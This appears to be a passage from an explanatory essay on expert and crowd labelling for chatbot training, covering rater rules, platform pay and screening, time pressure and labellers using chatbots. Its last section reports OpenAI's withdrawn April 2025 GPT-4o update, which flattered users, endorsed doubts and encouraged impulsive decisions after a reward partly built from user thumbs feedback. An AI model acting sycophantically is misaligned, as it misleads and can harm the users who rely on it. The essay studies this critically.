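Szymanski and colleagues studied only one team, and the conditions were unusually favourable. The experts trusted the university and wanted the chatbot to succeed, and said they would have been less comfortable helping a for-profit company. Even so, one worried about handing over "all my tips and tricks". Commercial developers have less goodwill to rely on, though they can pay for far more of an expert's time.

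### Google's raters and the skip button

Google pays contractors to rate answers from its chatbot, Gemini. Many of them work for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company. Until December 2024, they were instructed to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or maths. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a contractor with no scientific background who gets a specialised question about cardiology.

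The news site TechCrunch then saw new internal guidance that reversed the rule. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, raters could no longer skip a prompt because it required specialist knowledge. They were to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that the subject was outside their field. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the task to somebody better qualified.

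The effect of the new rule depends on what Google does with the notes. A rater who knows nothing about cardiology can still tell whether an answer is badly formatted. If Google uses only that part of the rating, it gains information it would have lost if the rater had skipped the task. If it averages the rating with everybody else's, it will probably treat an impression of style as a judgement of medical quality. Raters may also find it hard to rate only the parts they understand, since the workers in Hosking and colleagues' study let their overall impression influence their judgement of facts even when told not to.

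Google told Engadget that the ratings cover style and format as well as content, and that they "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help to measure how well its systems work. If so, the ratings aren't training labels and the rule can't distort a reward model, though it could still distort a decision about which model to release.

In September 2025 the Guardian reported that raters were also short of time. According to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, one told the newspaper that she had to work faster while handling answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. GlobalLogic's raters earned $16 to $21 an hour. Google again replied that raters' feedback doesn't directly affect its models.

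The report drew on interviews with ten of the thousands of people who do this work, according to Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*. People unhappy with their jobs have more reason to talk to a journalist, so ten interviews can't show how many raters feel rushed. The evidence for the change to the skipping rule is stronger because it comes from a document, and Google explained the new wording without disputing it.

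### From generalists to specialists

Other developers have moved towards specialists instead. In September 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, had laid off at least 500 of its roughly 1,500 data annotators. The company told them by email that it would scale back general "AI tutor" roles and give priority to specialists. xAI said publicly that its specialist tutors were adding huge value and that it would increase their number tenfold, in fields such as science, finance and medicine. It gave no figures to show that their labels had produced better models.

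Experts on a company's staff can at least ask what a task is for, but most expert labelling goes through intermediaries such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, which hire people by the project and sell the data to developers. Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment platform and changed direction when AI companies kept asking it for professionals who could produce training data. Its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic.

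By its own account, Mercor had over 30,000 contractors in late 2025 and paid them over $1.5 million a day. By August 2026 it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That comes to about $50 per contractor per day in 2025 and $133 in 2026. At $45 an hour, a rate Mercor has offered copywriters and video editors, $133 pays for about three hours' work. These averages suggest that many contractors work part-time or spend much of their time waiting, but the company's figures don't show which.

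The growth was partly due to the limits of ordinary preference labels. By around 2024, people in the industry worried that training on ratings had produced chatbots that sounded clever but weren't reliable enough to be useful. Programming was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. Developers therefore began paying professionals to write rubrics that would serve as tests for other kinds of work.

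Pay for expert labellers varies widely. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal, reports that a dermatologist could earn up to $250 an hour through Mercor and a poet up to $150. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's count of advertised rates, puts typical offers for US residents in law, medicine and finance at $24 an hour on the lowest-paying platform and $300 on the highest-paying. The lower figure is only a little more than Google's raters earned. So two developers who both say that professionals labelled their medical data may have bought very different kinds of labelling.

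### How platforms screen their experts

The platforms advertise their workers' credentials. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 workers with degrees, and Surge AI mentions lawyers who have argued before the US Supreme Court. A developer can't tell from either claim who will label a given batch of drug questions. The word "specialist" can also cover many kinds of knowledge. Минфин's *Стартап Mercor платит более $1 млн в день экспертам в различных областях* (2026), an article from a Ukrainian financial news site, mentions experts in internet memes who train Grok and may well be suited to labelling humour.

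Mercor's applicants first talk to an AI interviewer. The Turkish news site bianet reports that such interviewers assess the technical depth of an answer but also analyse speech, including pacing, pronunciation and how often a candidate says "um". If these features affect hiring, the interview could favour people who merely sound knowledgeable.

Mercor says it accepts only 1% to 2% of applicants. That rate reflects how many people want the work and doesn't show how well the interview identifies those who can do it. A platform could test its screening by giving new contractors a few questions with known answers in their own field, then checking whether interview scores predict who answers correctly.

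### Less time for each task

In March 2026 the journalist Josh Dzieza reported on interviews with more than 30 people who do this work for The Verge and New York Magazine. A Chinese translation, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), appeared in October. The workers write questions, ideal answers and rubrics, and grade chatbots' answers against rubrics that others wrote. Nearly all who worked through Mercor said that as a project went on, the requirements grew while the time allowed and the pay shrank.

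One of them, a retail specialist, had to invent requests that a model would fail at. Her time allowance fell from eight hours per task to five, then to three and a half. bianet reports a similar case involving a communications expert. Her client sharply reduced the time for each task, and she then got no pay for tasks that ran over. The project also tripled its workforce, and her work dropped from 20 hours a week to a total of three hours over her last two weeks.

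A shorter time limit doesn't always make the work worse. People get faster with practice, and a client may find that the original limit was far too generous. But checking is the first thing an expert under pressure can drop, because the label doesn't show whether it was done.

Time limits can also distort the records that developers would use to set them. Mercor's contractors run software called Insightful, which logs their hours to the second. A television writer told Dzieza that he switched it off while he read the instructions and kept working unpaid when a task ran over, because he feared losing his place on the project. The client's records then understate how long the task takes. If enough people do this, the recorded times will seem to justify cutting the limit again.

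In *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, by the non-profit research group AlgorithmWatch, workers in five countries say the platform Outlier mostly didn't pay them for training and meetings. Unpaid training gives labellers a reason to skim the guideline, the document meant to pass expert knowledge on to them. Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quotes a passage from Dzieza's report in which workers get no answer when they ask how long an evening's tasks will last, and swap advice on staying awake.

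Platforms have contractors at later stages review what others have written, and people can lose their place after a poor review. Reviewers miss some errors, and OpenAI's critic model found mistakes in data that people had rated flawless. Reviewers may also mark down experts who rightly disagree with the rubric, which would discourage the kind of dissent that helped organisations to learn in March's simulation. The contractors don't say how reviewers handle such disagreements, but bianet's communications expert says that her rubrics kept changing and her team leaders rarely answered questions.

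### Projects that end overnight

Contractors also lose work with little or no warning. The first Mercor contractor in Dzieza's report had been writing rubrics for two days when the project paused, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. A consultant for the Russian company Yandex told bianet that he and about 30 colleagues learned by email that their two-year project was over. Longreads (2026) excerpts an essay by a screenwriter who was hired for and dismissed from seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor told her that it tries to give "as much notice as possible when these projects change".

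A team that breaks up also loses its shared sense of how to judge hard cases. The Yandex team had two years to develop one. A team that lasts two days has none to lose, because it breaks up before learning which cases are hard.

Newcomers can help by questioning what everybody else accepts, as they did in March's model, but only if some of the old team stays and somebody listens to the newcomers. Business Insider reported in November 2025 that Mercor had scrapped a project for Meta, in which contractors had ranked answers from different models, and then offered some of the contractors a new project that looked much the same. Little knowledge may have been lost if the same people moved to the new project, but the loss could have been large if the best-qualified had found steadier work in the meantime, since people with other options are usually the first to leave.

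### Working for an unnamed client

Contractors usually don't know whose model they are training or what it will do. Projects have code names, managers refer to "the client", and contracts forbid people to discuss the work, sometimes even with colleagues. One man who marked exactly when speakers started and stopped talking could only guess that he was improving a voice assistant.

The purpose hardly matters for that task, but it matters a great deal for the warfarin question. An answer for a pharmacist can assume knowledge that a patient wouldn't have, and the right amount of caution depends on whether a doctor will read the answer before anyone acts on it. An expert who doesn't know the audience has to guess, and two experts who guess differently will disagree for reasons unrelated to medicine. Coyne's complaint that labellers don't know which role they are playing applies more strongly here,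 because these labellers can't find out who is asking.

Secrecy prevents labellers from favouring the client's products or guessing which answer it hopes will win, and developers have ordinary commercial reasons for hiding their plans. But a client can withhold its name and still tell contractors, in one sentence of the guideline, that the readers will be patients.

These accounts give good reason to think that hiring experts isn't enough to preserve their expertise in the labels, but they don't show how much is lost because of working conditions. Dzieza, the Guardian and Business Insider interviewed about 100 labellers in total, some of whom may have found the journalists because they had a grievance. Минфин reports that Business Insider's more than 60 interviewees described work that could pay thousands of dollars a month but was often monotonous and chaotic. None of the reports compares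 label quality under different working conditions. A platform could do so cheaply by giving the same experts similar comparisons with generous and tight time limits, with and without a description of the audience, and counting how often their verdicts change.

### Labellers who ask a chatbot

An expert short of time can get a language model to do the work. The retail specialist eventually switched off the monitoring software, pasted her requests into Copilot and ChatGPT, and asked how to change them so that the models would fail. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded machine-written and, if it did, had it rewritten to sound more human.

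Relying on a chatbot's suggestions defeats much of the purpose of the task. A developer pays a retail specialist to find weaknesses in the model that only someone with retail experience would think of. A chatbot is more likely to suggest weaknesses it can already describe, and the model may fail in other ways in a real shop.

The platforms forbid the practice. Mercor told the Wall Street Journal, in the article that Mint reprinted, that its tracking software had caught some contractors using AI to critique AI. It gave no rate, and a company that sells human expertise has little reason to publish one. The retail specialist worked with the software switched off, so a count of the contractors caught would understate how many use AI this way.

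Researchers have estimated how many ordinary crowd workers use language models to do their tasks. In 2023 Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of a small group of Mechanical Turk workers had used one to summarise medical abstracts. In a larger follow-up on Prolific the estimate was around 30%, and it fell by about half when the researchers asked people not to use AI and made copying and pasting harder. In a survey that Zhang, Xu and Alvero published in 2025, 34% of participants on an online research platform said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions.

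All three figures concern writing, where a chatbot saves the most effort. Choosing between two answers takes one click, so labellers have less to gain by cheating unless the comparison is hard, which is when a developer most needs an expert. A choice copied from a chatbot is also harder to detect than copied prose. The rate of cheating among professionals paid $150 an hour could be lower, because they have more to lose, or higher, because their tasks are longer.

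Copied labels can be correct. A lay labeller who asks a good chatbot about warfarin will probably choose answer B and improve the data. The loss is greatest when the developer wants an independent check. In the earlier example, the pharmacist's disagreements with the model exposed 6.4 of its 8 mistakes in 100 comparisons. If the pharmacist had copied a third of the verdicts from the same model, the disagreements would have exposed only about 4.3. Agreement between the two would also have risen, which the developer might have taken as a good sign.

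### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer can also receive expert judgement intact and then overrule it because of other evidence. OpenAI described such a case in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published in May 2025 after it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

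OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data. It had also added a reward based on users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under answers. OpenAI considers this signal useful in general, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the users' feedback probably made the sycophancy worse.

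This looks like distortion caused by a slight but consistent preference for agreement among a very large number of users. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs data, so its account of the cause is an informed guess.

Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about how the model behaved:

| Evidence | What it indicated |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of behaviour and ability | Generally good results, but no test tracked sycophancy |
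| A trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on checks by experienced testers | Some testers thought that the model felt slightly off |

The testers' expertise was in how a model ought to behave, which they had learned from long use. They weren't subject experts like the pharmacist. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Like Polanyi's police witness, they could recognise that something was wrong but couldn't describe it.

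OpenAI released an update that had good test results, despite a few people's unfavourable impressions, because users had responded well to it. It later called this the wrong decision. It finished rolling out the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

The case is an example of dilution in a company's decision. The company had the testers' judgement and understood it, but gave it less weight than quantitative evidence. Adding more users to the trial would not have helped, because they would also have liked the flattery. A person can judge within seconds whether an answer is pleasant, but the harm from a chatbot that endorses a bad decision may take weeks to appear.

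The account comes only from OpenAI, after the event, and leaves out facts that would help to judge the decision. OpenAI doesn't say how many testers had doubts, or how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well. Ignoring the concern was understandable if testers had raised the same vague one about every second release, but it should have carried much more weight if they rarely did so.

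OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases based on testers' impressions, even when the metrics look good. To know how far to trust those impressions, it would need to record each tester's verdict before a release and compare it with what happened afterwards.
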